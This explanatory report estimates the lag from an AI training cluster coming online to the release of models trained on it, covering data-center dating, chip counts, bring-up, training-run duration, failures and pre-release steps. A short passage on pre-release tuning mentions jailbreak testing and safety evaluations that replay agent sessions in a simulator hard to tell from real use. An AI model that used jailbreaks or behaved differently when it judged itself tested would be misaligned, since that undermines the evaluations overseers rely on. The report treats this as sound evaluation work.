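# The lag between a training cluster coming online and the release of models trained on it

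## What counts as a cluster coming online, and as a model trained on it?

A training cluster is a large set of AI chips networked to work together on one job, called a training run, which produces an AI model. The chips are mostly Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) or a cloud company's own designs, such as Google's TPUs. During a training run, which takes weeks or months, software adjusts the billions of numbers, called parameters, that determine what the model outputs. These clusters fill data centers that often take a year or more to build, and much of the construction shows up in satellite images, permits and company statements.

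The lag is the time from a cluster coming online to the general release of a model trained on it. A cluster comes online when a stated part of it first has power and working chips, and general release is when the public or any paying customer can first use the model. People date both events in different ways, which can change the measured lag by most of a year.

### Clusters and their size

A data center is different from a cluster. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, defines an AI data center as one or more buildings near each other (less than 10 km apart, as a rule of thumb) that share a hardware owner or operator and run specialized AI hardware. The buildings may not be networked together, and a company may use them to experiment, train models, or run finished models for users. So one data center may hold one cluster or several, and some of its chips may never be used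 for training.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled a dataset of about 500 systems for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Ideally they would have counted only chips that can train one model together, but public reports almost never describe the network. They therefore treated all the linked AI chips on a contiguous campus as one system. They included campuses with weak networks because upgrading a network costs only about 10–20% as much as the system itself. A published cluster size is best read as an upper limit on the number of chips one training run at that site could use.

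The simplest measure of a cluster's size is its number of chips. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Chip counts are hard to compare across chip generations, and they can mislead even within one generation. Nvidia's GB200 unit contains two GPUs, but trade reports of 50,000 "GB200" chips usually refer to 50,000 GPUs.

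For this reason analysts convert to H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100. The conversion counts FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides the combined peak speed of all the chips at a site, in operations per second on 8-bit numbers, by the H100's 1.979 × 10¹⁵. (Nvidia's data sheet gives twice that figure because it assumes a shortcut that most training runs do not use.) The site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, part of its Stargate building program, has an estimated peak of 2.02 × 10²¹ operations per second, or about 1.02 million H100-equivalents. Real runs do not reach the peak, and Pilz and colleagues assume that training achieves 40% of it.

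A site's size in megawatts can refer to either IT power or total facility power. IT power feeds the servers, network and storage. Total facility power also includes cooling and other overheads, and is typically 20–50% higher. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 824 MW of IT power for the Abilene site, while news stories usually describe it as 1.2 gigawatts, which is its total facility power. Each of the eight buildings draws about 103 MW of IT power and 147 MW in total.

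Power also matters because Epoch AI usually estimates the number of chips from it. Its analysts count cooling units on satellite images, estimate how much IT power those units can support, and divide that by the power draw of the chips the owner was probably buying at the time. They judge that 80% of their IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. They often have to guess the chip type as well.

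### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and the base model

Pretraining is the first stage of training and usually the longest. The model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data, piece by piece. The resulting base model can continue a text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it further. One method is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks such as solving a mathematics problem or writing code, a checker scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

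Several released models can share one base model, each with more RL or a different kind, so a company can release a new and better model without having pretrained anything on its newest cluster. Pretraining and RL also use hardware differently. Pretraining requires thousands of chips to stay synchronized and constantly exchange updates, whereas much of RL consists of generating attempts at tasks, which separate copies of the model can do in parallel with looser connections between them.

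### The forecaster's claim

The lag matters to people outside the companies because, if construction is visible and bigger clusters make better models, anyone who watches construction should be able to anticipate jumps in AI capability a year or more ahead. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes computing power as strongly correlated with what models can do. The same reasoning can also be used to predict slowdowns. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that scaling would slow because a tenfold increase in chips over GPT-5 would need either a data center of 1 to 2.5 gigawatts, which did not then exist, or training spread over several sites.

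The claim holds only if three things are true. Outsiders must be able to see the cluster early, while it is still under construction. The lag between cluster and model must be at least fairly steady, so that the date of the model can be predicted from the date of the cluster. And the model must be a marked improvement on its predecessors. Meeting one condition does not guarantee the next, since a photograph of a finished building does not show what the owner will run inside it or how well the result will work.

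Seeing the cluster early looks like the easiest of the three. AI data centers have bulky cooling equipment outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators and a substation. Free, low-resolution satellite images are enough to show land clearing. Developers in the United States normally need air-quality permits for the generators, and the applications are often public and may include blueprints. Epoch AI's analysts read which county in Mississippi one group of Amazon buildings was in, and found them because they already knew what an Amazon data center looks like from above. Some sites are harder to identify. Amazon's standard design, for example, has no obvious external cooling. The database of AI data centers covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

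Two other intervals are easy to confuse with the lag. Construction time runs from the start of building work to the cluster coming online. Advance notice runs from the first public evidence of the cluster to the general release of the model. If that first evidence is land clearing at the start of construction, advance notice is construction time plus the lag, so a forecaster could have more than a year's warning even when the lag is well under a year. Epoch AI's essay uses "lead time" for the whole period from planning a project to deploying its model, but says the term is hard to define precisely.

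### Measuring the lag

In a hypothetical cluster, the first building starts running on 1 March, half the site is running by 1 June, and the whole site by 1 December. The company puts a model trained there on general release the following 1 February. The lag is 11 months counted from the first building, 8 months from half the site, and 2 months from the full site.

The other end moves too. Suppose the company's own staff had the model from 1 December and a few chosen customers had a limited preview from 1 January. The same cluster and the same model then yield nine different lags:

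| Cluster counted as online from | To internal use (1 December) | To limited preview (1 January) | To general release (1 February) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First building (1 March) | 9 months | 10 months | 11 months |
| Half the site (1 June) | 6 months | 7 months | 8 months |
| Full site (1 December) | 0 months | 1 month | 2 months |

The best starting point depends on how much computing capacity the run needed. A run that needed half the site could not have fit there before June, and it did not need the buildings that opened later. Pilz and colleagues estimate the required capacity by dividing a run's total FLOP by its duration in seconds and then by the 40% of peak performance that they assume chips achieve. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of that size would need about 73,000 H100-equivalents to finish in 100 days, a small fraction of the largest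 sites of 2026, or half as many to finish in 200 days. The capacity needed therefore depends on how long the developer is willing to wait, and Epoch AI finds that training times for frontier language models have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020.

The completion of the full site is a poor starting point for measuring the lag. Pilz and colleagues estimate that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company-owned systems had about ten times the computing power that the largest training runs required. Their calculation leaves out the experiments that precede a run, and they had to estimate the duration of many runs, but a tenfold gap leaves a lot of room for error. Plans also change. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts and then moved that capacity elsewhere. A lag measured to or from the "full planned site" would therefore have changed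 even though no chip or model did. The lag can also be negative, if a company releases a model before the site is finished.

General release is an easier endpoint for outsiders to date, because companies seldom announce when their staff began using a model. But the capability exists before release, perhaps by months, which matters to anyone who worries about what a model does inside the company that made it.

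"Trained on" is also ambiguous. The developer of the invented model might have pretrained it on the new cluster, pretrained it on an older one and used the new cluster only for RL, or done only part of either stage there (training can also span several sites). The lag would be 8 months in each case, but it would measure how long it takes to turn new chips into a new base model only if the developer did the pretraining on the new cluster.

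In this report, the headline lag is the time from the date the cluster first had enough capacity for the training run to the model's general release. Where the capacity the run used is unknown, the headline lag starts at the first working racks (cabinets of chips) and is marked, because this earlier start makes the lag look longer. The other dates appear beside the headline lag where sources give them, along with the stage of training done on the cluster. If the run on the invented cluster needed half the site, the headline lag is 8 months, compared with 11 months from the first building and 2 months from the full site.

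### What the dates in Epoch AI's database mean

Most public dates for recent clusters come from the Frontier Data Centers Hub, which Epoch AI opened in November 2025 with 13 American sites and has since extended to 96 sites worldwide. Each site has a timeline, and Epoch AI defines the date of an entry as the "as-of date" for the status that the entry describes. This is weaker than the date on which something happened. At Abilene the dates of the five increases in capacity rest on five different kinds of evidence:

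| Date in the timeline | Running by then, in H100-equivalents | What the date rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 127,000 (building 1) | A satellite image, close to an announcement on 30 September that the first phase was live |
| 24 December 2025 | 255,000 (buildings 1–2) | The expected completion date in a Texas building filing, which later images fit |
| 23 May 2026 | 509,000 (buildings 1–4) | An estimate: one month after Oracle, which owns the chips, indicated that only 200 MW was running |
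| 10 September 2026 | 764,000 (buildings 1–6) | The date of an Oracle earnings call |
| 1 November 2026 | 1,019,000 (all eight) | An estimate from how far building 8 had got in March |

These dates can be too early or too late. Oracle told investors on 10 September that it had delivered six buildings, so the chips may have been ready earlier, while a completion date in a filing is a plan that builders can miss. The November date may also be too early. Epoch AI reasoned that building 8 looked in March as building 3 had looked the previous September, and that building 3 started running seven months after that, in April. In the same timeline, building 3 now starts running in late May, after eight months, which would move building 8 to late November.

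Company statements can also be ambiguous about when a site came online. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, records that OpenAI and Crusoe, the site's developer, announced the first 200 MW phase as operational in September 2025. Epoch AI was not convinced that the announcement covered both buildings, and dates the second building to December. It also notes that some companies call a site operational once it draws power, while others wait until a computing cluster is online.

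Epoch AI often has no direct evidence of when the first building at a site began operating. In that case it assumes that operation began 150 days after the roof was completed, or later if cooling or power equipment was still missing. Such a "first operational" date is an educated guess about the first building, so it corresponds to 1 March in the invented example. For their older dataset, Pilz and colleagues mostly used the date of the first public report that a system existed. They expect these dates to be a few weeks to a few months late, so lags measured from them will tend to be too short.

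Epoch AI expects its operational dates to be within three months of the truth 80% of the time for sites that held the record for the largest data center, and within six months for all other sites. An 8-month lag could therefore be 5 to 11 months at a record-holding site, or 2 to 14 elsewhere, even without any dispute about which building or release to count. Abilene does not hold the record at any point in that series, so the wider margin formally applies to it, although it is among the best-documented sites in the database. Epoch AI also revises dates after publishing them. According to its *Changelog*, Oracle's statement led the analysts in April 2026 to move buildings 3 and 4 from 1 April to late May, and in the same review they moved buildings 7 and 8 from July to November.

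The database is even weaker on who trains what. Epoch AI names a user for 71 of the 96 sites and labels its confidence in each, and contracts between AI companies and chip owners are often secret. A site's user can also change. xAI (now SpaceXAI) built its Colossus 1 cluster in 2024 and trained its own model Grok 3 there. Yet Epoch AI's table of record-holding sites names Anthropic as the user even in the row for September 2024, because the label describes the site as a whole, not its state on that date.

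## What has to happen before a training run on a new cluster is finished?

Once a cluster has power and working chips, engineers still have to test the chips, get the training software working on them, and rehearse the run at a small scale. They then pretrain the model and train it further with reinforcement learning, while parts of the cluster keep breaking. The stages overlap, and software work can start long before the first rack arrives, so adding up the length of each stage overestimates the total time.

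### Delivery, installation and bring-up

Large sites usually fill up one building at a time. In each building, contractors have to install power and cooling, bring in the racks and connect the network. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and the first working chips, which has to cover all of this work, so installing the racks probably takes only part of that time.

Bring-up is the installing, testing and repairing that turns delivered chips into a cluster that can sustain a long run. It includes burn-in, which means running the chips at full load so that weak ones fail before training starts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives one of the fullest recent accounts of bring-up, on a cluster of Nvidia GB300 racks. Before a node (a tray with four GPUs) joins the cluster, and again after every repair, it has to pass a test of 2 to 2.5 hours that stresses the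 GPUs, the processor and the network links. Many nodes can take the test at once, so testing need not take long. Repairs probably take longer.

A training run does not use all of a cluster's chips, even when the cluster is healthy. Each GB300 rack holds 72 GPUs in 18 nodes. Reflection used the 16 best nodes in each rack and kept the other two as spares for lower-priority work. Beam's pretraining used 6,144 GPUs, so it occupied 96 racks containing 6,912.

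Bring-up is hardest when the chips are new. Nvidia's H100 servers hold eight GPUs each, whereas its GB200 NVL72 system joins 72 GPUs in one liquid-cooled rack through a copper backplane. The Financial Times described months of overheating, leaks, software bugs and connection faults before suppliers began shipping the racks at the end of the first quarter of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating*. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that nobody had yet done a large training run on the racks, that the backplane was still unreliable after extensive burn-in, and that the tools for diagnosing its faults were poor.

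More than four months after the first shipments, even the most experienced operators could not yet train a frontier model on the new GB200 racks. Patel and Nishball, who write for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, thought this progress was only slightly slower than with earlier generations and expected much better software by the end of the year. The move to the next generation, the GB300, seems to have gone more smoothly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Large scale shipments of Nvidia GB300 servers tipped to start in September*, although coolant was still leaking from GB200 racks already in data centers.

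Clusters also keep getting more reliable after they start running jobs. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a platform that ran large training jobs on 1,688 to 2,144 accelerators early in their service life, from March to early August 2025. The average time before a large job failed rose substantially as engineers added automatic fault detection and recovery, and by July most disruptions no longer needed human intervention. Some of the improvement may have come from the hardware getting past its early faults.

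### Moving the software and testing it

Training software relies on low-level routines written for a particular generation of chips. A faulty routine can give slightly wrong numbers without crashing and spoil the model, so engineers have to check the arithmetic before they trust a new cluster. Reflection keeps a reference version of each important operation, feeds the same inputs to the new version, and compares the results. Its engineers then train a series of models of increasing size to confirm that the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training data, has not changed.

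These checks can lead engineers to change the model's design. When Reflection moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, its engineers found that one routine gave incorrect results for a particular internal dimension of the model. They switched to a smaller dimension that more software supported, which let them resume their experiments sooner, and they saw no loss of quality.

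Training runs on new chips also take longer at first, because the chips' software is still improving. Patel and Nishball ran the same benchmark, training a model the size of GPT-3 on 128 H100s, with successive versions of Nvidia's software. The chips achieved 34% of their peak speed in January 2024 and 54% in December. A run that would have taken 100 days with the first version would take about 63 with the last.

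Much of this work can happen while the cluster is still under construction. According to ZenML's *Training and Deploying GPT-4.5*, a summary of a discussion OpenAI published, work on GPT-4.5 began about two years before the training run because OpenAI expected a new cluster. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the company could not have trained the model on exactly the software it had used for GPT-4 (quoted in *GPT 4.5*, glennklockwood.com). Deciphr's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, another summary, adds that the team had to choose between delaying the run to resolve known problems and fixing them during it. This choice affects whether a difficult bring-up leads to a late start or a slow run, but outsiders cannot tell which option a company chose.

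Shortly before launch, Reflection ran the final software and settings at reduced scale and compared the loss, speed and memory use with the predicted values. Developers can also use small runs to predict how good the large model will be. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a forecast of the model's score on a multiple-choice science test, extrapolated from smaller runs across four orders of magnitude of compute. The forecast was only slightly too low. A developer may therefore have a good idea of the result on some benchmarks before the main run begins, whereas outsiders have to wait for the release.

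### How long pretraining takes

The length of the main run follows from four quantities:

run time = training compute / (number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into training the model. Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3, close to the 40% that Pilz and colleagues assume. An H100 peaks at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, the format developers have commonly used for pretraining. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so the cluster delivers about 10²⁶ FLOP a month, and a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about three months.

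The H100's peak speed on 8-bit numbers is twice its peak on 16-bit numbers, so a developer who trained entirely in 8-bit, at the same utilization, would finish in half the time. A run the size of Grok 4's would need about 73,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days at the 8-bit peak, or about 146,000 at the 16-bit peak.

The example for a cluster built in 2025 and 2026 is a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times as large, on a site that grows at the pace Epoch AI estimates for Abilene. The table assumes that the run uses 16-bit numbers, that utilization is 40%, and that the company uses the whole site for this one run.

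| Buildings running | H100-equivalents | FLOP per month | Time for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two (December 2025) | 255,000 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 11 months |
| Four (May 2026) | 509,000 | 5.3 × 10²⁶ | 5.7 months |
| Six (September 2026) | 764,000 | 8.0 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 months |
| Eight (November 2026) | 1,019,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 months |

Small runs on such a site take very little time. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do about 70 GPT-4-scale runs in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's training took. Companies have mostly used extra capacity for bigger runs and more experiments rather than for finishing the same run sooner.

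Beam's pretraining run provides a check on the formula. Reflection counts six FLOP per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so pretraining with 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% utilization, 6,144 GPUs, each with a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, would need 7 days, but pretraining took 21.9 days. Utilization averaged 18%, and only 77% of the elapsed time went into steps that counted toward the final model. With both figures, the formula gives about 20 days.

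The formula works, but a forecaster who assumed the usual 40% utilization would have been wrong by a factor of three. Beam, like many recent models, activates only a small part of its parameters for each token. Such models tend to achieve lower utilization because their chips spend more time exchanging data. At Beam's utilization, the run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would take almost 11 months on six buildings instead of 3.8.

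### Failures during the run

Most large training runs are synchronous, so if one GPU fails, the whole job stops. The software has to find a replacement, reconnect all the chips, and reload the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model and the state of its training). Any work since that checkpoint is lost.

Meta logged 466 interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3's pretraining on up to 16,384 H100s. Of these, 47 were planned, for maintenance or changes to the setup. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, and GPU faults alone made up 58.7%. Automation handled nearly everything. People had to step in significantly only three times, and more than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training.

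Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report later figures from Meta. A recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day and kept 95–97% of its time. For 100,000 GPUs they put the interval between failures at 18 minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of 504 GPUs over 55 days, cites an outside estimate of one failure every 30 minutes at that scale. Dividing each count by the number of GPUs allows a rough comparison:

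| Run or estimate | GPUs | Interruptions | Per 1,000 GPUs per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | up to 16,384 | 419 unexpected in 54 days | 0.5 |
| Recurring job, in Salpekar and colleagues | about 32,000 | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 0.3 |
| Beam, in *Beam Model Technical Report* | 6,144 | 103 recoveries in 21.9 days | 0.8 |
| Estimate in Salpekar and colleagues | 100,000 | one every 18 minutes | 0.8 |
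| Estimate cited in *From Detection to Recovery* | 100,000 | one every 30 minutes | 0.5 |

The companies counted differently, and the second row assumes eight GPUs per server. Beam's run broke down more often per GPU than Llama 3's but less often per unit of computing power, because each of Beam's GPUs has more than twice the peak speed of an H100.

Recovery also gets slower as clusters grow. Salpekar and colleagues found that reconnecting the chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000, and that a full recovery could take 10 minutes. If failures come every 18 minutes and each recovery takes 10, only 44% of the time is left for training. They reduce this loss by dividing the cluster into groups of thousands of GPUs, each holding a full copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts and the others keep training. This cuts the interruption to 3 minutes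 and raises the share of time spent training to 80%. A run that needs three months of uninterrupted computing would take almost seven months at 44% and under four at 80%.

The 44% figure depends heavily on the estimate of one failure every 18 minutes. At the per-GPU failure rate of Meta's own 32,000-GPU job, a 100,000-GPU job would fail about every 50 minutes, and the ordinary method would leave about 80% of the time for training even with 10-minute recoveries. The larger cluster may have been less reliable, or the 18-minute estimate may be cautious.

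Some faults take more than a restart to fix. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to seven servers that were corrupting numbers without reporting an error, and each investigation took several hours to several days. Network trouble can slow a job without stopping it. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on software for communication between GPUs, cites a finding that slowdowns from congestion last 72 minutes on average.

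Reflection's engineers won back much of the lost time during the Beam run. Across its 103 recoveries, the median time to the first new step was under 10 minutes, but the run needed another 50 minutes to get back to 95% of full speed. In 19 cases it crashed again before the speed had fully recovered. For the last fifth of the run, Reflection restarted the job with all its fixes, and the share of useful time rose from 73% to 92%, so a company's first long run on a new cluster will probably be slower than its second.

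### Why developers stop when they do

The formula doesn't determine how long a run lasts, since a developer can always train for longer to use more compute. But a longer run delays the release, and in the meantime competitors can start new runs with better chips and algorithms.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this trade-off into a model. A developer with a fixed budget must finish by a deadline T and chooses the date S on which to buy chips and start. Chips improve at a yearly rate g, so the computing speed that a dollar buys grows as H₀e^(gS). By the deadline, each dollar has produced

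F = H₀e^(gS) × (T − S)

Starting later makes the first factor larger and the second smaller. F is highest where its derivative with respect to S is zero, which gives g(T − S) = 1, so the best run lasts 1/g years. With the 2022 estimate of g = 0.28 for chips alone, that is about 3.6 years. Later runs also benefit from better algorithms, which make each FLOP worth more, and from larger budgets. Both add to g and shorten the best run. With all three included, the optimum fell to 6.5 months.

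Epoch AI has since updated the inputs, estimating that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the performance a dollar buys in chips improves 1.35-fold. As continuous growth rates these are 1.10 and 0.30, which add up to 1.40, so the optimum is 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months. Uncertainty about the trends gives a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The update leaves out growing budgets because Epoch AI thinks developers can add newly bought chips during a run, so they don't need to wait for bigger budgets before starting. In May 2026 it also added to the 2022 essay a case in which the developer adds chips as budgets grow but keeps the algorithms it started with. With the older inputs, the optimum in that case is 10.2 months.

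Actual runs are shorter, but training time has grown 1.4-fold a year, based on data from 38 models. If that trend continues, runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so once they stop lengthening, developers will need more chips to keep compute growing at the same rate. Until then, lags from earlier clusters will tend to understate the lag for newer ones, unless the other stages get shorter.

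*Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested the model on 95 past runs and found that it described developers' behavior poorly. The average run used a type of GPU that was about two and a half years old, so developers were evidently not timing their runs to get the best hardware. The model also leaves out the value the chips still have after the run. But the longest run in the data lasted six months, which is within all the model's limits except the tightest, which was 5.4 months at the time. In a reply, a member of Epoch AI wrote that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but that an upper limit of about a year should still roughly hold.

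The model is therefore more useful as an upper limit than as a forecast. Its equation may also explain why developers stop well short of that limit. With the updated inputs, a three-month run delivers about two-thirds as much effective compute per dollar as an 8.6-month run ending on the same day, and a six-month run delivers about 94% as much. The last few months of a very long run add little, and the developer has no new model to sell during that time.

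### Starting before the site is finished

A developer need not wait for the whole site. Suppose a company wants to do the run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP on a site with Abilene's schedule, again at 40% utilization:

| Plan | Start | Finish |
|---|---|---|
| Start with two buildings and add two more when they are ready | 24 December 2025 | 28 August 2026 |
| Wait for four buildings and use only those | 23 May 2026 | 11 November 2026 |
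| Wait for six buildings and use only those | 10 September 2026 | early January 2027 |

The first plan has the longest training run, at eight months, but finishes first by a wide margin. It also shortens the lag measured from later buildings, since training ends eight months after the first two buildings start running but 13 days before the sixth does.

Some evidence suggests that developers can start a run on part of a site and add GPUs later. Meta ran one stage of Llama 3's pretraining on 8,192 GPUs and other stages on 16,384. It also started with small batches of data and enlarged them as training went on. Large clusters are harder to use efficiently with small batches, so a run that starts on part of a site may lose less training speed than the chip count suggests. Salpekar and colleagues describe a network to which Meta can add buildings over time. Messages between GPUs in different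 buildings take about 30 times as long as messages within a rack, so each group of GPUs stays within one building and only the less urgent traffic crosses between them. Since a group can drop out and rejoin while the rest keep training, a new building could in principle join in much the same way.

It is unclear how often companies grow a pretraining run like this. According to the LessWrong post, members of the research group EleutherAI claimed that OpenAI changed hardware partway through training GPT-4, but this is hearsay. The practice also makes the headline lag harder to measure, because no single date marks when the cluster had enough capacity for the run.

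### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

After pretraining, Beam went through two rounds of what Reflection calls midtraining, on more specialized data and longer texts, which took 69 and 25 hours. Its engineers then fine-tuned the model on example answers and started the main RL campaign, which lasted about four weeks on roughly 10,500 GPUs and produced more than 100 million attempts at tasks. The RL campaign used about twice as many GPU-days as pretraining, which is usually described as the main computing job.

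RL is also less affected by the failures of new hardware, so it can start on a cluster that is not yet reliable enough for a long synchronous run. During Beam's RL campaign, about four or five GPUs generated attempts for every one that updated the model's parameters. If a GPU generating attempts failed, the software could usually replace it without stopping the rest of the job. Reflection recorded 99 failures, and its systems resolved 89 of them automatically. About 16% hit the part that updates the model and forced a full restart. The company changed the size of that part several times without losing progress, so chips could join or leave as they became available.

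The developer also decides how long RL lasts. Reflection reports that Beam kept improving as the company added RL compute, with no sign of leveling off. The timed stages add up to about 54 days: 22 of pretraining, 4 of midtraining and 28 of RL. That excludes fine-tuning, the final merge with a separately trained safety model, and testing before release. Pretraining with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a hundred times the compute used to pretrain Beam, takes about three months on 100,000 H100s. With a four-week RL campaign after that, the model would be finished at least four months after the start.

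## What holds a model back after its training is finished?

After training a model, a company still has to adjust the model's behavior, test it, decide who gets to use it first, and find enough chips to run it for customers. This stage took OpenAI about seven months with GPT-4 and probably less than two with GPT-5.5. It has probably shortened because companies now do much of this work during training.

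When companies say a model has "finished training," they sometimes mean only that pretraining is over, and reinforcement learning (RL) may continue until shortly before release. The comparisons below start from the end of pretraining where that date has been reported. They therefore include RL, so adding them to the RL times in the previous section would count some weeks twice.

### Tuning, testing and early users

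Final tuning teaches a model, among other things, which requests to refuse. It can take several rounds because people keep finding jailbreaks, prompts worded to get around the refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was still running new attacks on the model two days before launch.

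Safety evaluation measures how often the model misbehaves. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes how the company estimated this before the model had been used much outside OpenAI. Its engineers took recent anonymized conversations between users and GPT-5.4, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last reply, and used software to label the new replies. They also tested GPT-5.5 as a coding agent (a program that carries out long programming tasks by itself) by replaying sessions from inside OpenAI. Real replays could have changed live systems, so they built a simulator to imitate the responses of outside tools. When they asked another model to pick the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones, it was right only 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing.

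A company that has built tests like these can presumably rerun them quickly on each new model, and it can run them before the model is final. Some of the sessions OpenAI replayed came from a "pre-final version" of GPT-5.5 that its staff were using. Nearly 200 early-access partners also gave feedback before release, and a group of Nvidia employees tested the model for several weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*.

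An OpenAI chart of its median researcher's daily spending on AI gives one indirect clue to when internal use of Astra began. The figure stayed around $150 into July 2026, then climbed to roughly $600 by late August. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) guesses that the climb began when staff got access to Astra, which would be about six weeks before release. The climb could also have another cause, such as researchers handing more of their work to models they already had.

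Companies often release a model in steps. On 3 September OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organizations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* said that all paying ChatGPT subscribers, and developers using the company's programming interface (API), would get the model "over the coming days". The launch version refused advanced cybersecurity tasks such as writing a working attack for a known flaw. OpenAI planned to loosen those limits over the following weeks through Daybreak, its program for people who defend computer systems. General release therefore came a few days after 3 September, but most customers still could not use some of the model's most advanced abilities.

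### How long the stage has taken

| Model | Earliest known point | General release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training finished, August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| GPT-5.5 | Pretraining finished, March 2026 (press reports) | 23 April 2026 | 3 to 8 weeks |
| Claude Mythos and Fable 5 | Limited preview of Mythos, April 2026 | 9 June 2026 (Fable 5) | 6 to 10 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | Internal use, late July 2026 (Willison's guess) | Days after 3 September 2026 | About 6 weeks |

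OpenAI gave the August 2022 date in its safety report on GPT-4. It spent the following months evaluating the model, having outside experts attack it, and improving it in response, so "finished training" in the report probably means pretraining was over.

The date for GPT-5.5 is less certain because the March 2026 figure comes from press reports, but OpenAI's own documents allow a rough check. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, gives February 2026 as the latest date for any of the training data, so training ended at most 81 days before the release on 23 April. The February data may have been used only in later tuning, in which case pretraining could have ended earlier. But OpenAI's web crawling for the model continued until about December 2025. If pretraining included the newest of those pages, it ended less than five months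 before release, which is still a shorter gap than GPT-4's. OpenAI also states that GPT-5.5 is not a modification of an earlier model, so it probably has a new base model, which makes the comparison with GPT-4 fair.

The Anthropic example covers a different interval, from limited preview to general release. Anthropic opened a limited preview of Claude Mythos in April 2026 and put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general release on 9 June, so a few chosen customers had a model of this class at least six weeks before everyone else. The interval leaves out any time between the end of Mythos's training and its preview, so it is a minimum for the delay after Mythos was trained. It may also include further training, since Fable 5 was a separate release.

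The table has too few models to support an average, and its four gaps are measured from four different starting points. In all three 2026 cases, though, the known gap is under three months, which is short compared with the margin of error on the date when a cluster came online. A forecaster who allowed seven months for this stage because GPT-4 took that long would have predicted GPT-5.5's release several months too late.

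### Waiting for enough chips to serve the model

Serving a model, or running it for its users, requires chips of its own, and a popular model may need more chips for this than for training. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, argued in late 2025 that the need for these chips can hold back the best models for a year or more after the hardware to train them exists.

His argument starts with the chips' memory. To answer a user, a group of chips has to hold all the model's parameters in fast memory, along with working data for each conversation. This works best when the fastest links join all the chips. An H100 server has about 0.6 terabytes of fast memory, and a GB200 rack has about 14. A hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 5 terabytes. It would fit into one GB200 rack with plenty of room for users' data, but it would need at least eight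 H100 servers, joined by a slower network. The company could still serve it on the older machines, but slowly and at a high cost.

Nesov estimates that it takes 18 to 27 months from the first deliveries of a new system for a company to have enough of the newer machines for a large user base. The first cloud customers get access after 6 to 9 months, and installing enough machines takes another 12 to 18 months. Until then, he argues, the company has to offer flagship models small enough for its older servers, or train larger ones that it can barely afford to run.

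Nesov applied this to OpenAI in late 2025. SemiAnalysis had estimated that the company needed 1.4 gigawatts for serving that September. The GB200 sites he knew of, chiefly a 200 MW phase at Abilene and Microsoft's 300 MW Fairwater data centers, fell well short of that. He concluded that GPT-5 must be a smaller model, intended for the older servers.

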